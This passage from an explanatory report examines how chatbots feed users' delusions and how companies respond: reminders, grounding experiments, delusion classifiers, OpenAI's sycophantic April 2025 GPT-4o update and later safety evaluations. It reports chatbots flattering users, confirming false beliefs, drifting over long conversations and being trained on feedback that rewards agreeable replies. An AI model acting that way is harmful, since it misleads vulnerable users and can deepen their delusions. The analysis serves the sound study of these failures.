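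A sudden change of manner can also become part of the belief. If a persona has been affectionate for weeks and turns clinical within one reply, a user who believes in it may conclude that the company has silenced it. Codependent AI, a blog written in Claude's voice about these reminders, describes some of the discussion in 2025 as drifting towards the idea that "we're being targeted everywhere", an idea the blog presents as exaggerated. But the hidden instructions are real, which makes them unusually good evidence to someone who already believes that powerful people are suppressing a discovery.

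The model can also fit a reminder into the delusion. Gemini advised Lee to keep taking his medication so that he could go on cataloguing glitches. This is the kind of advice a safety instruction is meant to produce, but Gemini's reason for it came from the delusion.

Anthropic has since relied more on guidance in the system prompt, which applies from the first message and so avoids a sudden change mid-conversation. Claude's system prompt already contained similar wording in 2025, and the blog Codependent AI quotes a leaked prompt for Claude Opus 4.6 with almost the same sentence about mania and psychosis. The blog also reports that reminders came back in 2026 with more specific triggers, but this is weak evidence because a chatbot's account of its own instructions may be invented.

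Newer models may also need less reminding. Anthropic had several models continue conversations about self-harm between users and an older Claude, and tested whether they could recover from the older model's replies. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91 per cent of the time and Sonnet 4.5 73 per cent, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 4.1. These results may not apply to delusions, because a model could be good at recognising a crisis but unable to give up a theory it had helped to build.

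### Compulsory notices

New York and California require some chatbots to give users regular reminders. New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025. It covers systems designed to simulate a lasting, human-like relationship, for example by remembering earlier conversations and asking unprompted questions about the user's feelings. Operators must tell every user that they are not communicating with a human. This notice is required at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and then at least every three hours while the interaction continues.

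California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, also requires reminders every three hours, but only for users the operator knows are minors. The reminders must tell them to take a break and state that the chatbot is not human. For adults, the operator has to disclose that the chatbot is artificial only if a reasonable person might otherwise take it for a human.

Legislators had companion apps in mind, and it isn't certain how far the definitions cover general assistants such as ChatGPT. If New York's rule had applied to Allan Brooks's 300 hours with ChatGPT, he would have seen up to a hundred notices. None would have contradicted anything he believed, because he knew he was talking to a machine and his error was about encryption. The notice doesn't contradict Spiralism either, since an awakened AI would still not be human.

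These notices are also addressed to the user. Neither law requires the operator to add them to the model's context, so the model may continue as before. A reminder to take a break seems more likely to help someone who has hardly slept, but California requires it only for minors, and users can dismiss it with a click.

### One instruction or several?

An instruction to the model can be much more specific than a legal notice. *Grounding* means bringing a conversation back to checkable facts, including what the model is and what it cannot do. *Periodic grounding* does so at regular intervals, whether or not anything has gone wrong. In a 2026 workshop paper, *A Prompt-Masked Pilot for History-Dependent Safety Degradation in Multi-Turn Conversational Agents*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues compared periodic grounding with a single safety instruction and with no intervention.

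The researchers created nine simulated users and ran a 12-turn conversation for each user under each of the three conditions, 27 in total. Two OpenAI models then scored how far the chatbot had confirmed the user's unsupported beliefs, on a scale from −1 to 4. The researchers removed the inserted instructions before scoring so that the scoring models wouldn't see them.

Periodic grounding lowered the average score by 0.55 points compared with no intervention (95 per cent confidence interval 0.32 to 0.73). The p-value, 0.0078, is the probability of a difference at least this large if each of the nine simulated users' results had been equally likely to go either way. Nine results can go up or down in 2⁹ = 512 combinations, and 0.0078 is 4/512. If grounding had failed to improve the replies to two of the users, at least eight combinations would have been as extreme as the real one. So at least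 eight of the nine got better replies with grounding, and the average doesn't depend on one or two large improvements.

Repeating the instruction made no detectable difference. Periodic grounding and the single instruction differed by 0.03 points, with a confidence interval from 0.20 in favour of grounding to 0.18 against it. An opening instruction may not wear off within twelve turns, in which case the experiment couldn't have shown the main advantage of repeating it.

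The scoring may also have favoured both interventions. A simple classifier correctly identified the condition from the chatbot's replies in 15 of 27 conversations, compared with nine expected by chance. The scoring models might therefore have detected a cautious style and scored it more favourably, regardless of how the replies affected the false belief.

### When to remind a model, and of what

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment, though not on delusions. Four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played a student with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) who tells a friend about the school day. Models tend to lose such a character as the conversation continues, and the student becomes more attentive and organised. After every fourth turn of the 28-turn conversations, four models rated the student's symptoms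 on an 18-item questionnaire with a maximum score of 54.

The researchers compared three kinds of prompt. One repeated the full description of the student, and another was a two-sentence reminder to stay in character. For the third, a separate model identified which symptoms had faded or become exaggerated and wrote a correction for the current situation. Some prompts came on a fixed schedule and others only when the score had moved by more than about four points. The first rating averaged between 26 and 28 in every condition.

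| Prompt | Timing | Typical number per conversation | Final score | Reduction in rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 7.6 | – |
| Short reminder | Fixed | 3 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Short reminder | After drift | 5 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full description | Fixed | 3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full description | After drift | 4 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Specific correction | After drift | 3 | 18.9 | 87% |

The last column covers only the part of the conversation in which prompts could have an effect. In that part, the score fell by 2.39 points per rating without prompts and by only 0.32 with specific corrections. Even the best condition ended well below its starting score because the model had already lost much of its character before the first prompt.

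Prompting the models only after they drifted past a threshold had no overall advantage over prompting them on a fixed schedule. It didn't reduce the number of prompts either, because the models crossed the threshold so often. Leins and colleagues point out that this approach can only react after the character has changed, while a fixed schedule may act before then.

The 87 per cent figure probably overstates how well the corrections worked, because the separate model based them on the same questionnaire used to measure the result. The researchers tested specific corrections only in response to drift, so the table doesn't show how well they would work on a schedule. Models also did all the rating, including of conversations in which they had played the student.

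Each prompt's effect seems to have been brief. The software showed the prompt to the model for a single reply and then deleted it. The score hardly changed in stretches with a prompt and fell by about five points in stretches without one, though some of that difference comes from the steep decline at the start, before any prompts. A brief effect also fits how these models work, because once the prompt is deleted, the context contains only the reply it produced and all the older ones.

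A spiral might be easier to correct in one respect, because a reminder would return the model to its own habits, whereas playing the student requires it to act against them. But a user who is in love with a persona would certainly object to the correction, which the friend in this experiment never did.

In the theory by Bigelow and colleagues, each reply in another character's voice adds evidence for that character. This is a reason to act early, because a reminder that would have changed the conversation's course in the first week may make almost no difference in the third. In the earlier invented example, the other character had a 50 per cent chance after 16 examples and a 98 per cent chance after 64. Suppose a reminder subtracts 2 from the log-odds. It would cut the chance from 50 to 12 per cent after 16 examples, but only from 98 to 88 per cent after 64.

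### Telling the model that the user may be delusional

A specific correction requires a way to detect the problem. Shimgekar and colleagues used DelusionScore, their classifier that compares simulated users' messages with posts from mental health forums. In one version of the experiment, they told the chatbot the score of the user's latest message, from 0 to 1, before each reply and asked it to respond "accordingly", without explaining what that meant.

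Delusion-related language from the vulnerable simulated users rose by about 0.02 points per turn without the score and declined by nearly as much with it. The decline occurred with GPT-5 and with two small open models. The language changed in the same direction in conversations of 20 and 50 turns as in the standard 34.

In one example, a user thinks a website's moderators are targeting him. The chatbot's ordinary reply called this alarming and asked whether he had noticed other signs that they were watching him, which encourages him to look for more evidence of a plot. After reading the score, the chatbot said it couldn't confirm what the moderators intended and offered to explain how moderation usually works or how to appeal.

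The score itself may not have caused the improvement, because telling a chatbot that the user's message has a "delusion score" raises the possibility of delusion whatever the number is. Shimgekar and colleagues did not compare the real scores with random scores or with the same score every time. That comparison would show whether the model was using the score's value or responding to the word "delusion".

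The simulated users are another problem because they are language models and readily follow a change of subject. If the chatbot starts discussing appeals procedures, the simulated user will probably do so too, and the score will fall. The researchers warn that a lower score means less delusion-related language, not necessarily a weaker belief.

The score also depends only on the latest message. When Brooks was debugging his code, many of his messages must have looked like any programmer's. A classifier given one of those messages without the history can't detect that the program is supposed to break the world's encryption.

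Aquilina and colleagues tested seven remedies with four open models. The most effective, described earlier, had the model check for delusional beliefs and then write itself advice. Both steps seem necessary, since the check alone produced no clear drop in confirmed delusions, and advice without a check didn't make models more likely to suggest help.

Having the model assess the user's distress first helped only users who weren't delusional, multiplying their odds of getting a more harmful reply by 0.36. For delusional users, an estimated further factor of 2.69 brought the combined figure to 0.97, which is practically no change. In one conversation, the model correctly identified the user's distress but still went along with their passive self-harm.

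A permanent safety instruction in the system prompt worked surprisingly well for such a simple measure. It multiplied the odds of suggesting help by 1.71, compared with 1.91 for the check with advice. If a model suggests help in 20 per cent of its replies, that rate would rise to 30 per cent with the instruction and 32 per cent with the check. However, the instruction didn't clearly make models less likely to confirm delusions, so a chatbot could recommend a doctor more often and still confirm a user's delusions.

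Each simulated user responded to what the chatbot wrote, so conversations with different remedies soon diverged. Aquilina and colleagues accept that they can't separate a remedy's effect on a single reply from its effect on everything that followed. They propose testing the remedies on identical, fixed conversation histories.

### The cost of false alarms

Delusional conversations are so rare that most of the flags any detector raises may be wrong, a problem shared by OpenAI's search for signs of psychosis. Suppose severe distortion occurs in 0.076 per cent of conversations, the rate Sharma and colleagues found for Claude. A detector that catches 90 per cent of those and wrongly flags only 1 per cent of the rest will raise about 15 false alarms for each real case it catches. At least one of the detectors in Aquilina's experiment was far less accurate than that.

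Fiction is an obvious source of false alarms. Some of the forums used to build DelusionScore are about excessive daydreaming, and one theme in the simulated conversations was imaginative narrative, with keywords such as "scene" and "character". A novelist describing a heroine who hears voices could easily get a high score. Someone with an accurate but unusual complaint could too, such as an employee whose manager really is reading her email.

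The harm a false alarm does depends on how the model responds to it. If the model only becomes a little more careful about evidence, the novelist may not notice. But if it suggests that she is ill, or ends the conversation, 15 false alarms for every correct warning is too many. Weak detectors are therefore better suited to triggering mild responses.

Giving the detector more of the conversation would help it recognise a novel as a novel. It might also draw the detector into the same beliefs as the chatbot, though perhaps less strongly, because the detector would be reading the chatbot's replies instead of continuing its own. Gemini was in that position when Brooks asked it for a second opinion.

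### Changing a single reply

Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, tested how replacing one bad reply affects the rest of a conversation. Their system, SIM-VAIL, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play 30 kinds of vulnerable user, including people prone to psychosis or mania, in conversations with nine chatbots. The simulated users were instructed to draw out unsafe replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also rated each reply from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful).

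In each of 482 conversations, the researchers found the first reply that scored 7 or more. They then continued the conversation twice from that point, once with the original reply and once with a calmer version written by a language model.

The chatbot's next reply was less concerning after the substitution. Over the following five turns, the difference averaged 0.41 points and didn't detectably fade. This is better evidence of self-influence than the donated logs, because the two versions were identical up to the reply the researchers changed. But part of the effect may have come through the simulated user, who could also react differently to the calmer reply.

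The effect is real but small, less than half a point on a scale where the original reply had scored at least 7. Replacing the user's message just before the bad reply improved the chatbot's answer much more. Relative to the variation between conversations, this effect was about four times as large as the first. Its practical use is limited because a company can edit its chatbot's replies but not what its customers think.

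Having two versions of each conversation was important because some conversations improve without intervention. Weilnhammer and colleagues identified four typical courses that conversations take, and in one, the chatbot's replies became concerning and then recovered on their own. A company that added a reminder at the worst moment and then saw an improvement would wrongly credit the reminder with some of these recoveries.

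They suggest that a classifier could check each reply and have another model rewrite the dangerous ones before they reach the user or enter the context. The system would have to be good at spotting trouble early, though. Clinicians' ratings of individual replies correlated at only 0.49 with the automated ratings and 0.41 with each other, so even experts often disagree about which reply needs rewriting.

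Moore and colleagues point out that Aquilina's team and several others tested chatbots on delusions without using real conversations. The experiments by Liu, Leins, Shimgekar and Weilnhammer didn't use any either. Unlike a simulated user, who stays until the experiment ends, a real user who finds that the chatbot has become cold can switch to another one.

### Starting a new chat

Deleting the history is the most thorough way to restore a model's defaults. After a reminder, the model's earlier messages can still influence its replies, but a new chat removes them. Starting a new chat is also the only one of these remedies that users can apply themselves, for free, whenever they have doubts.

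Starting a new chat works only if the old beliefs don't carry over into it. Memory can bring them back in a short note that leaves out the objections. A summary, a saved persona or the user's first message can also bring them back. Someone who opens the new chat with "continue our work on the wall-signal effect" has supplied the premise again. To get an independent answer, the user would have to switch memory off and describe the evidence without the conclusion.

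A reset also deletes warning signs from the conversation. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 gave Lee safer answers after 50 turns than with no history, because the earlier turns showed that he was unwell. A five-turn limit would have repeatedly erased that evidence. Frequent resets could therefore do more harm than good with models like these, though they would probably have improved GPT-4o's answers.

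One compromise would be to keep a short record of the user's state, such as several nights without sleep or a plan to stop medication, and delete the shared theory. Existing summaries aren't designed for this. They make models less likely to suggest help and may also lead them to rehearse the delusion, according to Aquilina and colleagues.

### When the chatbot ends the conversation

Since August 2025, some Claude models have been able to end conversations. Anthropic treats this ability as an experiment and intended it for extreme cases of persistent abuse, partly out of concern for the models' possible welfare. It instructed Claude not to use the ability when users might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. The ability is therefore not a remedy for delusional spirals, and Claude should continue the conversation in the most serious ones.

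The design of this feature also limits how well it could interrupt a spiral. After Claude ends a conversation, the user can't send more messages in it but can open a new chat immediately. According to Anthropic, the user can also edit an earlier message and continue in a new branch, so that people don't lose important long conversations. A branch keeps all the text before the edited message, so if a user goes back only two messages, the model will have almost the same context as before, without its decision to end the conversation.

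When two copies of Claude talked to each other and could end the conversation, they usually stopped before the spiritual stage, which suggests that an exit can cut an escalation short. But the copies had nothing to lose, whereas a person may experience the ending as a rejection by a friend, or as proof that the company is afraid of what the person and the model have discovered together.

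## How OpenAI changed ChatGPT

A company can change a model's defaults in every conversation by retraining it, instead of adding reminders to individual conversations. OpenAI retrained ChatGPT's models several times in 2025 and 2026. Its documents describe one change that made the chatbot more sycophantic, and later changes meant to make it safer for people who are losing touch with reality.

### The update of April 2025

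OpenAI began rolling out a new version of GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Late on Sunday the company changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

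OpenAI trains its chat models with several reward signals, which score replies for qualities such as accuracy, safety and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and this feedback sometimes favors agreeable replies. The update also included newer data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

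Changes like these can do harm together even if none does alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the main signal scores a correction 3 points higher than a flattering reply, and that two changes each add 2 points to the flattering reply's score. The correction still scores higher with either change alone, but with both, the flattering reply scores a point higher and training makes it more likely.

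A thumbs-up also comes too early to reflect the harm in a spiral. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's user forum, quotes the company's first explanation, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A user delighted by a reply that calls a theory revolutionary may regret it three weeks later, but the rating stays positive.

Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests, had its own experts chat with the model, and gave it to a small group of users in an A/B test, which compares a new version with the old one. The automated tests looked good and the users liked the model. Some of the experts said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they didn't identify sycophancy as the problem. None of the tests required before release measured sycophancy, even though staff had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for some time. OpenAI trusted the users' reaction over the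 experts' unease and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat problems of personality and honesty as possible reasons to block a release. That was a sensible response to this failure, because an A/B test can't detect excessive flattery if success is measured by how much users like the responses.

The withdrawn update can't explain the best-known spirals. Allan Brooks asked ChatGPT about pi in May, after OpenAI had restored the earlier version, and Lopez's Spiral cases began to increase in early April, before the update was released. Lopez suspects that an update on 27 March caused that increase, and the rollback probably returned users to that version.

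### Safeguards in long conversations

On 26 August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges than in long ones. As a conversation grows, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might correctly give a suicide hotline when someone first mentions wanting to die, but after many more messages give an answer that breaks its rules.

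OpenAI's statement describes the problem without explaining it. The model's training can't wear away during a conversation; only the context changes. The statement doesn't separate the effects of the number of messages, the user's increasingly extreme claims and the model's own earlier replies. Its example concerns suicide, where the right answer is fairly clear from the first message, whereas a user's theory about numbers may only become alarming after a week.

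Another example in the same statement is closer to a delusional spiral. A user who hasn't slept for two nights says they are invincible and can drive around the clock. OpenAI conceded that ChatGPT might take this as play and encourage the idea by exploring it with curiosity. Grok and Qwen made a similar mistake in the replay tests when they treated sincere statements as role-play. This mistake can happen in a single reply, so longer-lasting safeguards would not be enough to prevent it.

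### GPT-5 and the two withdrawals of GPT-4o

GPT-5 became ChatGPT's default model in August 2025. OpenAI reported that the new model gave at least 25 per cent fewer poor responses in mental health emergencies than GPT-4o. The company withdrew GPT-4o at the same time but restored it for paying subscribers after they protested, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). Some had become attached to it, and others said they needed more time to move their creative work to a new model.

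On 2 September, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it would pass sensitive conversations to models that reason before they answer. It was testing this by the end of the month. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that the system chose a model separately for each message. So a user could write to GPT-4o, receive one reply from GPT-5, and then return to GPT-4o.

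Switching models this way resembles a replay test on real users, since the second model has to continue a conversation that the first one helped create. It may do this well, as GPT-5.2 did with Lee's conversation. But GPT-4o then answers the next ordinary message with most of the old history still in its context. Users attached to GPT-4o also noticed the switches, and Turley was responding to their complaints.

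On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, because only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. That would be about 190,000 people, based on Lopez's estimate of 190 million daily users. The company said that it had used feedback from GPT-4o users in GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that users could now choose a "Friendly" style and adjust the chatbot's warmth and enthusiasm. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms that the retirement went ahead on 13 February and that programmers could still use GPT-4o through the API.

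### How OpenAI graded the October 2025 update

OpenAI updated GPT-5 on 3 October 2025 to improve its replies to people in distress, and published the results on 27 October. More than 170 clinicians helped by writing ideal replies, rating replies or advising on the approach. The company wrote detailed guides to good and bad replies in three areas, then used them to train and grade the model.

OpenAI measured the improvement in three ways. A language model graded replies to more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each area. Psychiatrists and psychologists compared the new model's replies with GPT-4o's. OpenAI also estimated how often replies in real use fell short of its guides.

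| Area | August GPT-5, automated test | October GPT-5, automated test | Fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o, rated by clinicians | Estimated fall in substandard replies in real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and delusions | 27% acceptable | 92% acceptable | 39% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 50% acceptable | 97% acceptable | 42% | about 80% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 77% acceptable | 91% acceptable | 52% | 65% |

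The rise from 27 to 92 per cent is the most striking result but probably the least informative. OpenAI built the test around cases that its existing models handled badly, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). The choice of conversations therefore partly explains the August model's low score, as it does the drop in GPT-4o's rate when Moore and colleagues reran it on its worst excerpts. The same guides shaped both the training and the grading, so a high score mainly means that the model had learned to follow them.

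The clinicians' ratings are a better check, and they found a smaller improvement. If GPT-5 had started with 25 per cent fewer poor replies than GPT-4o and the October update had removed 65 per cent of the rest, the total reduction would have been about 74 per cent, but the clinicians found 39 per cent. They judged especially hard conversations, so the figures needn't match, but 39 per cent is the safer one to quote for replies to people with delusions. That figure is also uncertain, because two experts agreed on whether a reply was acceptable only 71 to 77 per cent of the time.

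OpenAI separately reported that its latest models stayed "over 95%" reliable in long conversations. The test consisted of conversations in which users asked for instructions for suicide or self-harm, though people often cite the result as if it covered delusions. A model could refuse every request for such instructions and still agree that a security agency was watching the user.

OpenAI published an example in which a user, late in a long conversation, writes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts and inserting new ones. The model answers, "No aircraft or outside force can steal or insert your thoughts." It acknowledges the user's fear, suggests a breathing exercise and mentions a doctor, a friend and a crisis line. Then it invites the user to keep talking. GPT-5.1, released the following month, also never advised a break in Sterna and colleagues' test.

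OpenAI also changed its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, to tell them not to affirm "ungrounded beliefs that potentially relate to mental or emotional distress". That wording fits the user who fears aircraft better than it fits Brooks in his first week, when he was enjoying himself and a cheerful question about numbers would not have suggested distress.

### The lawsuits and the attorneys general's letter

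In November 2025, lawyers filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI in California, including Brooks's. Four concerned people who had died by suicide. In the other three, the plaintiffs said that ChatGPT had caused or worsened their delusions. The suits allege that OpenAI rushed GPT-4o to market in May 2024 without enough safety testing and designed the model to hold people's attention through flattery, memory and imitated empathy.

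These are allegations, and OpenAI's published admissions support only part of them. The company has conceded that it released the April 2025 update despite its experts' doubts, but that was almost a year after the launch the lawsuits describe. OpenAI has also written that its goal "isn't to hold people's attention" and that it doesn't measure success by time spent. A court would need internal records to decide between these accounts. Brooks's suit is grouped with several others as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* so that the court can manage them together, but the grouping is not a ruling on whether their claims are true.

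In December 2025, 42 attorneys general, the chief legal officers of US states and territories, wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and other companies about sycophantic and delusional replies. They asked for safety tests before release, audits by outsiders who could publish without the company's approval, and a procedure for notifying users who had received harmful replies, which might have helped Brooks. The letter isn't a court order, but an attorney general can sue a company under state consumer law.

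### Multi-turn tests in 2026

In 2025, OpenAI's tests of long conversations were mostly replay tests. The *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) describes tests in which the new model had to respond to very long conversations that already contained bad replies from older models. By May 2026, the company was also using simulated users that react to what the model writes and try to draw out bad replies, according to the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026). It grades every reply in these simulated conversations, not just the last one as in its standard tests.

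OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card from August, gives the share of replies that kept to its policies.

| Model | Mental health | Emotional reliance | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 98.4% | 98.7% | 81.6% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, original version | 99.6% | 96.5% | 83.9% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | 99.1% | 98.9% | 96.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August version | 98.1% | 96.1% | 90.1% |
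| GPT-5.6 Luna, August version | 97.7% | 96.5% | 91.1% |

Newer models weren't always safer. In tests with simulated users, GPT-5.6 Sol broke the self-harm policy in 9.9 per cent of replies, compared with 3.3 per cent for the June model it replaced. OpenAI released it anyway, explaining that trials with real users had shown no increase in bad replies. Real crises are rare, so such trials may miss a moderate increase. But the simulated users are deliberately difficult, so the tests may exaggerate the increase.

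The mental health score of 98.1 per cent is the share of replies, not conversations, without a violation. If violations occurred independently, a conversation with 20 replies would have a 32 per cent chance of containing at least one. They probably cluster, because one delusional reply makes the next more likely, so fewer conversations would contain violations, but those that did would contain several. Because the score averages over whole conversations, it doesn't show which pattern occurred or whether replies get worse towards the end, which was the problem OpenAI had described in August 2025.

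Scores can be compared safely only within one system card. GPT-5.3 Instant scored 92.4 per cent for self-harm in the May card and 81.6 per cent in the August one. OpenAI cautions that its tests, graders and policies change over time, and that a card may use a later version of an older model.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports such a comparison from September. GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all three areas, while the smaller GPT-6 Sol and Luna showed no significant change from their predecessors. The October card, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), added another test, MentalHealthBench. These results predate the GPT-6.2 models, which OpenAI released in November.

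OpenAI also has a safeguard that collects warning signs from a user's separate conversations and passes them to the model. A record like this could carry evidence that someone is unwell into a new chat. So far the company has applied the safeguard to suicide and violence. It mentions biology and cybersecurity as possible extensions, but not delusions.

Other companies' published tests are hard to compare with OpenAI's. Anthropic's closest equivalent, which tests whether new models recover from an older Claude's replies about self-harm, resembles OpenAI's 2025 tests. xAI's model card for Grok 4.1 gives a rate of sycophancy, and Google's for Gemini 3 Pro compares general safety scores with those of the previous model. Both cards date from November 2025, and neither includes a measure of how a model answers a delusional user over a long conversation. Comparing the companies requires outside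 tests such as *DelusionEval*, which give every model the same conversation history.

### Warmth and agreement

Many people were unhappy with the safer models. When OpenAI finally removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, users mourned it on Reddit, according to ARY News' *OpenAI officially retires GPT-4o and legacy models* (2026). Most of them had presumably never been in a delusional spiral. They enjoyed the chatbot's company or found that its style suited their writing, and they lost it partly because the same style had been dangerous for a small minority. OpenAI accepted some of the criticism and promised in January 2026 to reduce "overly cautious or preachy responses".

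Enjoyment alone is weak evidence that a model is good for its users, since people in the A/B test also enjoyed the April update. But the test participants had used the update only briefly, and it would be condescending to dismiss the preferences of people who had worked with GPT-4o for more than a year.

One reply to them is that a model can address a user warmly without accepting the user's claims. It could tell the gardener with the router that his measurements were careful but that six plants along a warm wall can't show what the router does. In Sterna and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 4.5 was warm without agreeing.

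OpenAI's experience suggests the two are harder to separate in training. GPT-5.1 Instant, which the company described as more conversational, scored slightly worse than the October model on mental health and emotional reliance. In early measurements from real use, its replies seemed slightly better on mental health and slightly worse on emotional reliance, though neither difference was certain. The new model also followed instructions better and could reason before answering, so its friendlier manner may not have caused the decline. Users can now adjust ChatGPT's warmth, so OpenAI could test this by running the same simulated conversations at each setting.

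Separating warmth from agreement would help least with emotional reliance, because users can come to confide only in a chatbot even if it contradicts all their false beliefs. A different model with a "Friendly" setting also did not replace GPT-4o for someone who believed that a particular being was speaking through GPT-4o.
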